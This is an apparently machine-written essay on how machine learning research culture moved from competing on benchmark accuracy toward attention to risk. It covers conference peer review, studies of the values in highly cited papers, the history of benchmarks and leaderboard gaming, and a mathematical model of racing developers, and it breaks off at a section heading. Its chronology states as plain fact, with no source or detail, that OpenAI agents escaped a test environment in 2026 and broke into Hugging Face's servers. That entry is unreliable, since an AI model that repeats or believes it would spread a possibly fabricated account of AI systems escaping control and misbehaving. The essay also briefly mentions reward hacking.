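# How AI research culture moved from competing on capability towards attention to risk

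## What research culture is and how a change in it can be recognised

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Through the 2010s its researchers competed mainly on capability, meaning what an AI system can do, usually measured by test scores. They wrote little about downside risk, which covers the possible harms of a system or a piece of research, from discrimination and misuse to loss of human control. By 2026 this had changed, at least on the surface. One of the leading conferences makes every author answer questions about harm, the companies that build the most capable models publish safety policies, and AI safety is a research specialty with its own agendas and jobs. It is much less clear whether the change affects the choices researchers and companies make when they are in a hurry.

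The Royal Society's *Research culture* defines the term as the "behaviours, values, expectations, attitudes and norms" of research communities, and adds that this culture influences careers and how people conduct and communicate research. A report for UKRI, the United Kingdom's main public research funder, adopted this wording but noted that the term, though more widely used since 2018, had no tight definition. Attitudes are hard to observe, so in practice a field's culture means what its members reward, require, publish and are ashamed of.

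Much of research culture works through norms, which are shared expectations about proper conduct that people uphold by praise, blame or formal rules. *Optimists at Heart* (2022), an essay on why people study game-playing AI, cites the best-known list of scientific norms, which the sociologist Robert Merton drew up in 1942. His norms include that scientists should own results in common and should judge work without regard to who did it. They govern how scientists produce and judge knowledge, but none of them concerns what happens when somebody uses a result outside science.

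Some norms in machine learning are enforced with penalties. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to review other people's submissions and forbids them to have an AI do it. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, the organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out that would make an AI put telltale phrases into its review. They caught about 2% of authors this way and rejected those authors' papers, several hundred in all. The field can therefore punish conduct that its members find disgraceful, and one sign of a change in its culture since 2012 would be that carelessness about harm has come to count as such conduct.

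Other norms influence researchers without any penalty for breaking them. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives the example of AI personas, programs that stand in for human participants in user studies and social science. The idea comes naturally to researchers who value scale and efficiency, but it may conflict with the importance other disciplines place on involving and understanding actual people.

### How a machine learning paper comes about

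Suppose a team's task is to build a better program for naming what is in a photograph. The team takes a training set, a large collection of correctly labelled photographs, and adjusts its model until the model's answers fit the labels. It then runs the model on photographs it kept out of the training set and counts the errors to get the test score. When many teams use the same data and scoring rule, the combination is called a benchmark, and the best published score on it at a given time is the state of the art.

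A typical paper describes a new method and reports that it beats older ones on one or more benchmarks. Researchers also publish proofs, surveys and new benchmarks, but *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) observes that people in the field often treat good performance as enough to make a result worth publishing. A careful study of a plausible idea that brought no improvement is harder to publish. Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that tests with abundant data and computing power favour some methods over others, and so favour the organisations that can afford both.

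Machine learning researchers publish their most prominent work at yearly conferences. The leading ones are ICML, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). In the peer review for NeurIPS 2026, authors submitted their papers by 6 May, without their names and with at most nine pages of main text. Reviewers, who are researchers themselves, had until 25 June to read them. They gave each paper marks from 1 to 4 for quality, clarity, significance and originality, and an overall score from 1 to 6 (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had five days to reply. After two more weeks of discussion, an area chair, who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, weighed the arguments and recommended a decision. Authors heard the outcome on 24 September.

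The handbook also asks area chairs to encourage risk-taking and to remember that new approaches cannot match the state of the art at first. In 2026 authors could label a paper as a negative result, though reviewers were to hold such papers to a high bar. The organisers probably included this guidance because reviewers did not already behave that way.

NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 5,290 of them, or 24.52%, according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). It had 9,467 submissions in 2020, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, which also describes the strain on peer review. At least three reviewers assess each submission, yet a company that sells detection software found at least 100 invented citations in 51 of the accepted papers. A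 reviewer short of time can compare two test scores in a minute, but judging whether a method might hurt someone takes longer and probably requires knowledge that many reviewers lack.

Careers depend on these decisions because universities and companies look at publication lists when they hire, as do funders when they award grants. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) describe acceptance at the top conferences as a commodity by which others evaluate researchers, and note that authors write to win the approval of reviewers from their own community. In interviews for *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025), one researcher complained that academic computer science had come to reward publishing many papers. Another had disguised fieldwork as an "applications" section to improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

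Two older works, which *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) applies to AI research, suggest why such a system might neglect harm even if nobody in it is callous. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that people rewarded for measurable tasks may shift effort away from tasks that are harder to measure. Smaldino and McElreath modelled in 2016 how weak research methods can spread without anyone cheating when publication decides who succeeds. Neither work is about machine learning or harm, so this is an argument by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because test scores are among the easiest research results to measure, while an injury that might occur three years later in somebody else's product is much harder to measure.

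### Two communities that study harm

The researchers who did study harm formed two communities, AI ethics and AI safety. AI ethics researchers study harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. AI safety researchers study how to keep capable systems from behaving in unintended ways, being misused or escaping control.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes the different origins of AI safety and AI ethics. Safety began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked whether a machine far more intelligent than people might destroy humanity. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into five technical problems, including "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Ethics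 drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and examined systems already in use. When a system fails, safety researchers tend to suspect that its designers gave it the wrong objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective served and what older inequality the data reflected.

Ethics and safety researchers also formed separate communities. Ethics researchers built venues such as the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency. Safety research developed largely outside universities, around the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit safety community with its own forums, prize competitions and jargon. Its members relied heavily on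 trust and reputation, and Ahmed and colleagues saw a danger that they would all come to think alike.

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. In the network of co-authors, 83.1% of links joined people of the same category, and about 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two sides. But 51% of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both vocabularies, so the split is less clean than the network figures suggest. Still, the two sides disagree. Critics of safety argue that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms. Critics of ethics answer that an engineer cannot easily turn a call for justice into a change in a model. Anyone who measures "attention to risk" will therefore get different results depending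 on whether they count work on safety or on ethics.

### Four levels at which the culture could change

A change in research culture needs separate evidence at four levels: what researchers say, what they publish, what rules bind them, and what they do when caution would mean losing money or the chance to be first. It is not unusual or contradictory for a researcher to sign an open letter about the dangers of AI, return to a paper whose only subject is a higher score, fill in the conference's questions about harm in ten minutes, and then press for release before a rival gets there.

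Talk is the part of a research culture that changes most easily. One open letter shows little about a field because only people who agree with it sign it. Repeated surveys of a broad sample of researchers would be better evidence if answers to the same question changed over several years, including among researchers who do not work on risk.

Birhane and colleagues provide a baseline for publications. They took 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers. Ninety-eight papers did not mention any possible negative effect of the work, one mentioned such effects in passing, and one discussed them. Highly cited papers are a better guide to what a community admires than to its average output. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts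 Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach with a scheme of ten values that software can look for in abstracts. The scheme treats performance, ethics and societal implications as separate values.

Change at this level could take two forms. Papers mainly about risk could make up a larger share of all papers, or researchers doing ordinary capability work could start to deal with risk as part of it. If only the first happened, the field would have gained a specialty while everyone else carried on as before. Shares are more informative than counts here because the conferences have grown so much. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which criticises safety research for leaving out racial harm, finds that safety research's share of accepted papers at ten conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The paper deliberately uses a narrow definition and puts general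 work on reliability in a separate class. A broader definition would give higher shares and perhaps a different rate of growth.

A rule shows a change in culture when breaking it has consequences. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist that covers the effects of their work on society, and it refuses research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Reviewers can send a paper to ethics reviewers, who can comment on it but cannot reject it. The program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases. Under the handbook, a "no" on the checklist is typically no reason for rejection, and reviewers should reward authors for being open about possible harm. This is sensible, because authors who feared rejection would keep quiet about the harms they knew of. In effect, the rules push authors to disclose possible harm more than to hold back work that might cause it. When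 NeurIPS first introduced such a requirement, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warned that researchers need to think about harm before a project starts, rather than write about it afterwards. Strong evidence at this level would be projects that authors redesigned, or papers that a conference rejected, because of the harm they might do.

The fourth level is the hardest to observe. Caution is evidence of it only when it involves a sacrifice, and a company that postpones an unfinished model loses little by describing the delay as a safety measure. Stronger evidence would be a researcher holding back a result that a rival then published first, or a company giving up revenue or a lead, or moving staff and computing power from capability to safety. Outsiders seldom learn what alternatives a company considered, so they have to infer its motives from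 release dates, budgets and what competitors were doing at the time. Roytburg and Miller expect few such sacrifices, arguing that market forces favour usefulness heavily over harmlessness and that the largest firms carried on despite repeated open letters from leading scientists. Outsiders can also misread a slowdown, since a law or a public accident may force one without changing how people inside the company think.

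### A short chronology, 2012 to December 2026

- 2012: a neural network wins the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, an event that many treat as the start of the boom in deep learning.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines that surpass human intelligence.
- 2015: dozens of AI experts sign an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society.
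- 2016: *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives safety researchers a technical agenda.
- 2018: Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru show that commercial face-analysis systems make far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.
- 2019: the AI company OpenAI releases its language model GPT-2 in steps, citing the risk of misuse.
- 2020: NeurIPS requires a statement of broader impact with each submission.
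- 2022: OpenAI releases the chatbot ChatGPT.
- May 2023: prominent researchers and company heads sign a statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
- November 2023: governments hold the first AI Safety Summit, in the United Kingdom.
- 2025: safety papers outnumber ethics papers at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied.
- 2026: OpenAI agents escape a test environment and break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of other organisations.
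- September 2026: 20 countries and the European Union, without the United States or China, sign a non-binding declaration that AI should remain under human control.
- 6 December 2026: NeurIPS (2026) opens in Sydney, with satellite sites in Atlanta and Paris.

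## How competition for accuracy set research priorities

The rules of the 2012 ImageNet contest, where most accounts of modern AI begin, were by then about 25 years old. An American defence agency introduced them in the 1980s, after AI researchers had promised more than they could deliver and lost funders' trust. The rules won the funders back and gave researchers one clear way to get ahead, by lowering an error rate. The organisers did not score harm, so paying attention to it did not improve a researcher's ranking.

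### How a benchmark works

A benchmark becomes a contest when its organisers publish the training examples but withhold the answers to the test set. Teams build their models however they like, run them on the test examples and submit the results. The organisers calculate one error rate per team and publish the rates in a ranking, or leaderboard.

The team with the highest accuracy publishes a paper with a table that shows its result in bold, and the paper helps its authors win grants and jobs. Other teams then adopt the method, change something and try to beat the result.

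The answers have to stay hidden because a model can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them, which researchers call overfitting. Organisers usually also limit the number of submissions, because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers.

### From speech recognition to ImageNet

Researchers shared test data before they held contests on it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history of AI competitions in the early 1960s, when Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, each laboratory had tested its reading machine on its own samples, and the accuracy figures it reported were a poor guide to how the machine would do on other data. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% got only 19.6% of the Bell Labs characters right. Highleyman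 posted copies of the cards to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, and people used them as a standard despite his warning that a proper one would need more thought than he had given this one.

Competition for accuracy entered AI research through speech recognition. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history based partly on 45 interviews, describes how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had for decades given a few well-connected laboratories millions of dollars with few conditions. By the mid-1980s this arrangement was failing. In 1985 Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget, proposed that teams compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard. The winner would get the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

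Another manager, Charles Wayne, ran the first contest in 1987, with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system of hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical program that learns from recordings which sounds and words are likely to follow one another. Linguists had dismissed such programs as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly that year and easily the next, when there were more entries. Some researchers disliked the regular tests, and one compared them to being back in first grade. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, reports that people who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

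Companies took up the format in the 2000s. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings and held back roughly three million. Scores on half of those set a public leaderboard, and scores on the other half, which entrants could not see, decided the winner. Over nearly three years 5,169 teams submitted 44,014 entries. The winning model combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then the company also streamed films and could see what people watched, so predicting star ratings mattered less to it.

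ImageNet was larger and more public. Its creators gathered photographs from the web and paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to label them. The yearly contest ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 categories. Of these, 118 were dog breeds and three were kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). A program could make five guesses per photograph and was marked wrong only if all five were incorrect. The 2012 contest became famous because of its results.

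| Best entry of each team, 2012 | Error rate |
|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto), with extra training images | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, with the supplied images only | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | 26.2% |
| Oxford | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | 27.1% |
| Amsterdam | 29.6% |

SuperVision got about 164 of every 1,000 photographs wrong, while the runner-up, using the same training images, got about 262 wrong. SuperVision's error rate was more than a third lower, in a contest where less than one percentage point separated second place from fourth. The team's three members, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had trained a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units, with 60 million adjustable numbers. Training took about a week on two graphics cards. Koch and Peterson note that the design was close to one from 1989 and that the main change was its size. Google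 soon hired Hinton, and papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013.

### Cheap answers and open entry

In AI's first decades, two of its leading figures, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, disagreed about what intelligence was. McCarthy thought it was logical reasoning, Minsky thought it came from many limited parts working together, and neither could point to an experiment that would settle the matter. The 1987 speech contest settled a similar dispute within two rounds. Its measure of accuracy was crude and took no account of meaning or grammar, but both sides had agreed to it in advance. Funders also liked it because they could follow a falling error rate without understanding the method behind it.

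Competitions also appealed because outsiders could take part. An entrant to the Netflix Prize needed no knowledge of film or psychology, since the data was a large table of numbers with gaps to fill. A contestant using the pseudonym Simon Funk showed that matrix factorisation worked very well on it. Other researchers had proposed this technique for film recommendations in 1998, but nobody knew that it beat the usual methods until the Netflix leaderboard. Kaggle, a company founded in 2010 to run such contests, later had more than five million registered users. *Datasets* points out that many contributors have no link to a research institution and that a high place on a leaderboard can substitute for peer review.

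Having fewer gatekeepers also meant that newcomers had fewer chances to learn about research ethics or face awkward questions about the data. In the Netflix Prize dataset, for example, the company had replaced customers' names with numbers, but the researchers Narayanan and Shmatikov identified some customers by matching their ratings with reviews they had posted under their own names on a film website. Lawsuits and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry followed, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. Entrants could not have learned of the privacy risk from the leaderboard, which ranked only their predictions.

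### What an average score hides

An error rate gives every test example the same weight, so the score depends mostly on the largest group in the test set. TIMIT, a collection of recordings made for DARPA's speech program, contains ten sentences from each of 630 speakers, most of them employees of Texas Instruments. Seventy percent of the speakers were men; 578 were white and 26 were Black.

Suppose a benchmark tests a speech program on 1,000 people, 900 from group A and 100 from group B, and a new model replaces an old one.

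| | Group A (900 people) | Group B (100 people) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 810 right (90%) | 80 right (80%) | 890 right (89.0%) |
| New model | 837 right (93%) | 70 right (70%) | 907 right (90.7%) |

Overall accuracy rises by 1.7 points, which may well be a new state of the art. But group B's errors rise from 20 to 30, and a reader who sees only the last column cannot know this. In general, if a group makes up a share *p* of the test set, a one-point gain for everyone else offsets a loss of up to (1 − *p*)/*p* points for that group, or nine points when *p* is 10%. In a test set with TIMIT's proportions, a one-point gain for the other speakers would offset a loss of about 23 points for Black speakers.

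Calculating the two groups' scores separately takes minutes if somebody has recorded who the speakers are, as TIMIT's makers did, so the obstacle was seldom technical. Researchers reported one number because the ranking used only one, and they kept doing so until critics such as Buolamwini and Gebru published separate error rates for face-analysis systems.

Averages also mix up different kinds of mistake. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) read 200 papers from leading conferences on language and computer vision, including one on medical imaging. Most of the common measures they found were fairly insensitive to the type of error. Accuracy, for example, counts a false alarm and a missed case equally, so a program that overlooks ten tumours can get the same score as one that sends ten healthy people for a second scan. The papers typically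 gave no margin of error, no analysis of the model's mistakes and no concrete examples of its behaviour. Such evaluation can be adequate for deciding which of two learning methods is better, and Hutchinson and colleagues do not call it bad science. It becomes a problem when somebody takes the same score as a sign that a model is fit for use.

### What the most admired papers valued

The study by Birhane and colleagues, the source of the previous section's baseline figures on harm, is the most detailed examination of how this system shaped what researchers wrote. Six researchers from different disciplines read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each of the 100 highly cited papers, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They started with a list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, tested it on ten papers, and added other values as they found them.

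Two people independently marked 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time on individual sentences, but after correcting for chance, their agreement on which values a paper contained was only moderate. They agreed more on whether a paper tied its work to a social need and whether it discussed possible harm, which are the questions that matter most here.

After performance, the most common values were generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). The readers had looked specifically for autonomy, justice and respect for persons, and found them in none of the papers. Only 15% of the papers that emphasised efficiency mentioned needing few resources as a benefit, and faster methods were usually meant to let researchers train bigger models.

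Of the papers, 68% mentioned no social need, 17% named one without explaining how the work related to it, 11% explained the connection somewhat and 4% explained it rigorously. The 98 papers that did not mention any possible harm included some on picking people out of images, swapping faces and synthesising video.

These figures do not show that the authors were indifferent, because conference papers are short and a paragraph about misuse would have taken space from another experiment. Leaving it out still supports the study's conclusion about the field, since authors cut what they expect readers not to miss. The study covers papers only up to just before NeurIPS began asking for statements about harm. Birhane and colleagues also found that the share of papers with an author employed by a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% ten years later, so the later papers came from a somewhat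 different group of researchers.

### Why work without a score struggled

Researchers who wanted to study harm in these years could not easily produce a top benchmark score. Koch and Peterson found that a state-of-the-art result gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the main venues, though it was never sufficient. Hutchinson and colleagues came across few papers whose only contribution was a new dataset for an existing task. Birhane and colleagues add that reviewers do not consider criticising or repairing a harmful dataset novel, while researchers still face pressure to report scores on it.

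Authors who reported high scores also faced fewer questions about the rest of their work. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, summed up the attitude as "strong results excuse weak arguments". They suspected that reviewers accepted such papers partly because a rejected paper would be resubmitted to another conference with the same flaws. They describe how Melis and colleagues reassessed a series of published improvements in language modelling. The original authors had credited new network designs, but the gains came from more careful tuning of the settings. When Melis and colleagues tuned all the models equally well, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best.

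Lipton and Steinhardt also complain about the names researchers give to tasks. "Reading comprehension" had come to mean accuracy on particular datasets, which is not what a policymaker will expect on hearing that a machine comprehends what it reads. In one of those datasets, a program could answer 73% of the questions from a single sentence.

They rely on examples, many from their own papers, and acknowledge that they are speculating about causes. They also report a good objection based on the 2012 ImageNet paper, which introduced several techniques at once without testing each separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive at the time, and the result so important, that waiting for a cleaner paper might have done the field more harm than good. Still, reviewers who don't require an explanation of why a model works are unlikely to ask whom it might hurt.

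Competition for accuracy also shaped research that was meant to be about practical use. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) write in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that even papers in the application tracks of the big conferences tend to rely entirely on standard datasets. Authors promise social benefits in the introduction but then give evidence only for the score. Kou and colleagues contrast this with a smaller conference on deployed AI, where authors usually give more varied evidence that a system helped people.

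### The monoculture argument and a reply

Koch and Peterson argue more broadly that AI research lost variety by concentrating on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. They compare this to planting a single crop, which produces large harvests but reduces variety. They searched 90,000 papers from 14 venues, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords associated with five approaches. Output on deep learning rose sharply after 2013, while output on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

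They first point to career incentives. If a paper needs the best score, the safest project is to slightly improve the current leading model. After 2012 the most reliable way to do that was to use more data and more computing power, and a few companies had most of both. One Apple scientist told them that adding data and computation guarantees at least some gain, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. Researchers came to neglect other qualities they had once weighed against accuracy. Papers used to show learning curves, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and so favor methods that learn from little data. Tables of final scores largely replaced them. The winning models were harder to explain, used more electricity and needed datasets too large for anyone to clean of prejudice or private information.

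The publication counts are weaker evidence than the interviews. Researchers may have moved away from other methods because those methods worked less well, rather than because of career incentives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a similar argument in 2017 when colleagues complained that the field had turned into alchemy. He compared sticking to methods with a good theory when others work better to looking for lost keys under the street light. Koch and Peterson accept that the narrow focus sped up progress, and advances since they wrote have strengthened that concession. But this is compatible with their main point that researchers had little reason to develop methods that were slightly less accurate but much easier to inspect.

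Other critics doubted that benchmarks measured even accuracy. Statistics textbooks recommend using a test set only once, but a popular one is used for tens of thousands of evaluations. Each team keeps the changes that raised its score, so the whole field might slowly fit its models to one set of photographs. *Datasets* describes how Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar checked this by building new test sets for ImageNet and a smaller benchmark, following the original procedure as closely as they could, and running many published models on them. Every model scored lower, by about as much as the field had improved in five years, but the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original test sets.

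One possible reason is that researchers publish only clear improvements. Blum and Hardt turned this custom into a rule for leaderboards. Organisers announce a new entry's score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old score. Entrants then learn nothing from tiny differences, and Blum and Hardt proved that the best announced score stays accurate. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt adds that the ranking again stayed the same when researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on a deliberately messy collection of web images.

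The old rankings were sound as rankings of accuracy, and the suspicion that winners had merely overfitted to the test set was mostly wrong. Researchers could therefore use the rankings to choose between methods, but they are less reassuring about harm. A hospital or a police force needs to know whether a model is good enough to use, which depends on its absolute error rate, and that rate did not carry over to new photographs. Accuracy rankings also don't show who is affected by the errors.

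### Gaming the ranking

The reassuring results depend on competitors mostly following the rules. In May 2015 the Chinese company Baidu claimed an ImageNet error rate of 4.58%, just ahead of Google and Microsoft, which were both below 5%, according to the BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test*. The following month, ImageNet (2015) reported that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months. The rules allowed two submissions a week, or about 48 over that period. With so many submissions, a team can pick whichever of many similar models scored best by luck and use the test results to guide further research.

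The organisers said that Baidu's results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked the company to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised for a mistake. Baidu later dismissed a team leader who, as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*, had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The field plainly had a norm against exceeding it and was ready to enforce that norm, because people were offended by an unfair advantage in the race.

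Ten years later the most closely watched leaderboard was Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings using a method that, like chess ratings, accounts for the strength of each opponent. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) credits the site with unbiased comparison, because voters do not know which model is which, and with more varied questions than a fixed test can offer. The paper also warns that models can overfit to the formats and subjects popular with the site's visitors.

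*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million match-ups between models on Chatbot Arena and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many ratings inflates the result because chance affects each one. Suppose all 27 versions were equally good and chance alone moved each measured rating up or down, typically by ten points. The best rating would on average be about 20 points above the true value, while a rival who tested one model would on average get the true value. Real versions differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best is genuine. But Singh and colleagues also note that the site did not guarantee that customers could use the same version that appeared on the leaderboard.

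"The Leaderboard Illusion", a 2025 paper on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, estimates that Google and OpenAI models received about 19% and 20% of all visitors' requests, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received less than 30%. Companies can train on these requests. In an experiment, raising the share of such data in training from zero to 70% lifted a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had felt badly treated by it. The paper discloses this, and its proposals are modest enough for a rival to accept. It asks the leaderboard to publish every score, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, and apply the same rules to everyone when showing and retiring models.

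### Benchmarks in 2026

In 2026 developers still announce a new model with a list of benchmark scores, and customers, journalists and investors use the scores to compare models. Orr and Kang describe this pattern at the launch of Google's first Gemini model, which the company tested on more than 50 benchmarks and declared the best on 30. Tests now become outdated faster than they used to. Models improve so quickly that a test which separates them well one year may be nearly useless the next, and developers move on to a harder one.

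The evidence that rankings can be trusted comes mostly from image recognition, and Hardt gives reasons it may not apply to language models. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, so an outsider cannot tell which model has already trained on something like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice material before comparing them. Modern rankings also combine many tasks, so adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest. As models become better than the people who mark their answers, researchers turn to other models as judges, which tend to favour their own answers. When the model under test is at least as good as its judge, statistical corrections for this bias help no more than doubling the number of human-marked answers would.

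Researchers have also built benchmarks for bias, toxicity, truthfulness and energy use, and work on AI safety now relies heavily on automated scores. People who study harm now have numbers that reviewers can compare, which they used to lack. Orr and Kang are wary of these scores because they doubt that a score captures such qualities, and they expect companies to compete over them as they do over other benchmarks. A developer that can choose whichever of 27 versions scores best on helpfulness can do the same for harmlessness, and a flattering harmlessness score may persuade people to use an unsafe model.

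## How a race between developers discourages caution

A team that comes second on a benchmark can still publish its method and try again the next year, but a company that comes second in building or selling a new kind of AI system may gain far less than the first. The first company may win customers who are reluctant to switch, and use their money to hire the best staff. Precautions take time, so a race gives companies a reason to skip even those they believe in. Researchers call this pressure race dynamics. Much of the work on it is mathematical, because companies rarely reveal what they would have done without a rival.

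### A model with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out a simple model that later researchers have extended. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Safety, *s*, is the level of precaution a team chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).
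- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − *e*. Here *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's safe win. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it minds a rival's success as much as a disaster.

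Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others.

### Why even the leader takes risks

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by *d* and has chosen safety *s*. To win, the rival must cut its own safety below *s* − *d*, so that its extra speed makes up for its lower capability. It can do one of two things:

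- It can stay behind. The leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the rival, so the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. It then wins with a safety level just under *s* − *d*, and can expect about *s* − *d*.

The rival gains by undercutting only if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*, where *s* is the leader's safety. A win is worth *s* to the leader, so it chooses the highest safety that gives the rival no reason to undercut, which is *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

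With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6 and still win, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If the leader chose 0.8, the rival would overtake it, because winning with a safety level just under 0.5 would be worth about 0.5 to the rival, while staying behind would be worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula for the leader's safety level, which is the lead (Δ) divided by enmity.

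The weaker team never wins in this example, but its presence raises the chance of disaster from zero to 70%, because a leader with no competitor would choose complete safety. This happens even though both teams know the exact risk and strongly want to avoid disaster. If real races are similar, researchers could become much more worried about harm without making their employers much more cautious.

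### More teams and more information

In the full model the lead is random, so Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible leads. They also vary what the teams know. The table gives the results of their formulas when *µ* is 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
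|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams usually increase the danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, building trust between them and steering research towards methods where taking risks brings little advantage.

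"Racing to the Precipice", which models a race to build the first powerful AI, finds that, surprisingly, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about each other's capabilities or even their own. This is because a team that discovers it has a close rival has a strong reason to cut its precautions.

Later modellers have qualified this result. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that the better-placed side will probably win but may not. A side that is 0.3 ahead after subtracting safety might win 57% of the time when luck matters a lot, and 95% when it matters little. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads are decisive. Unless small leads are very decisive, it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. This is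 because rivals who discover that they are far apart relax, which outweighs the danger from those who discover that they are close.

### A race without a finishing line

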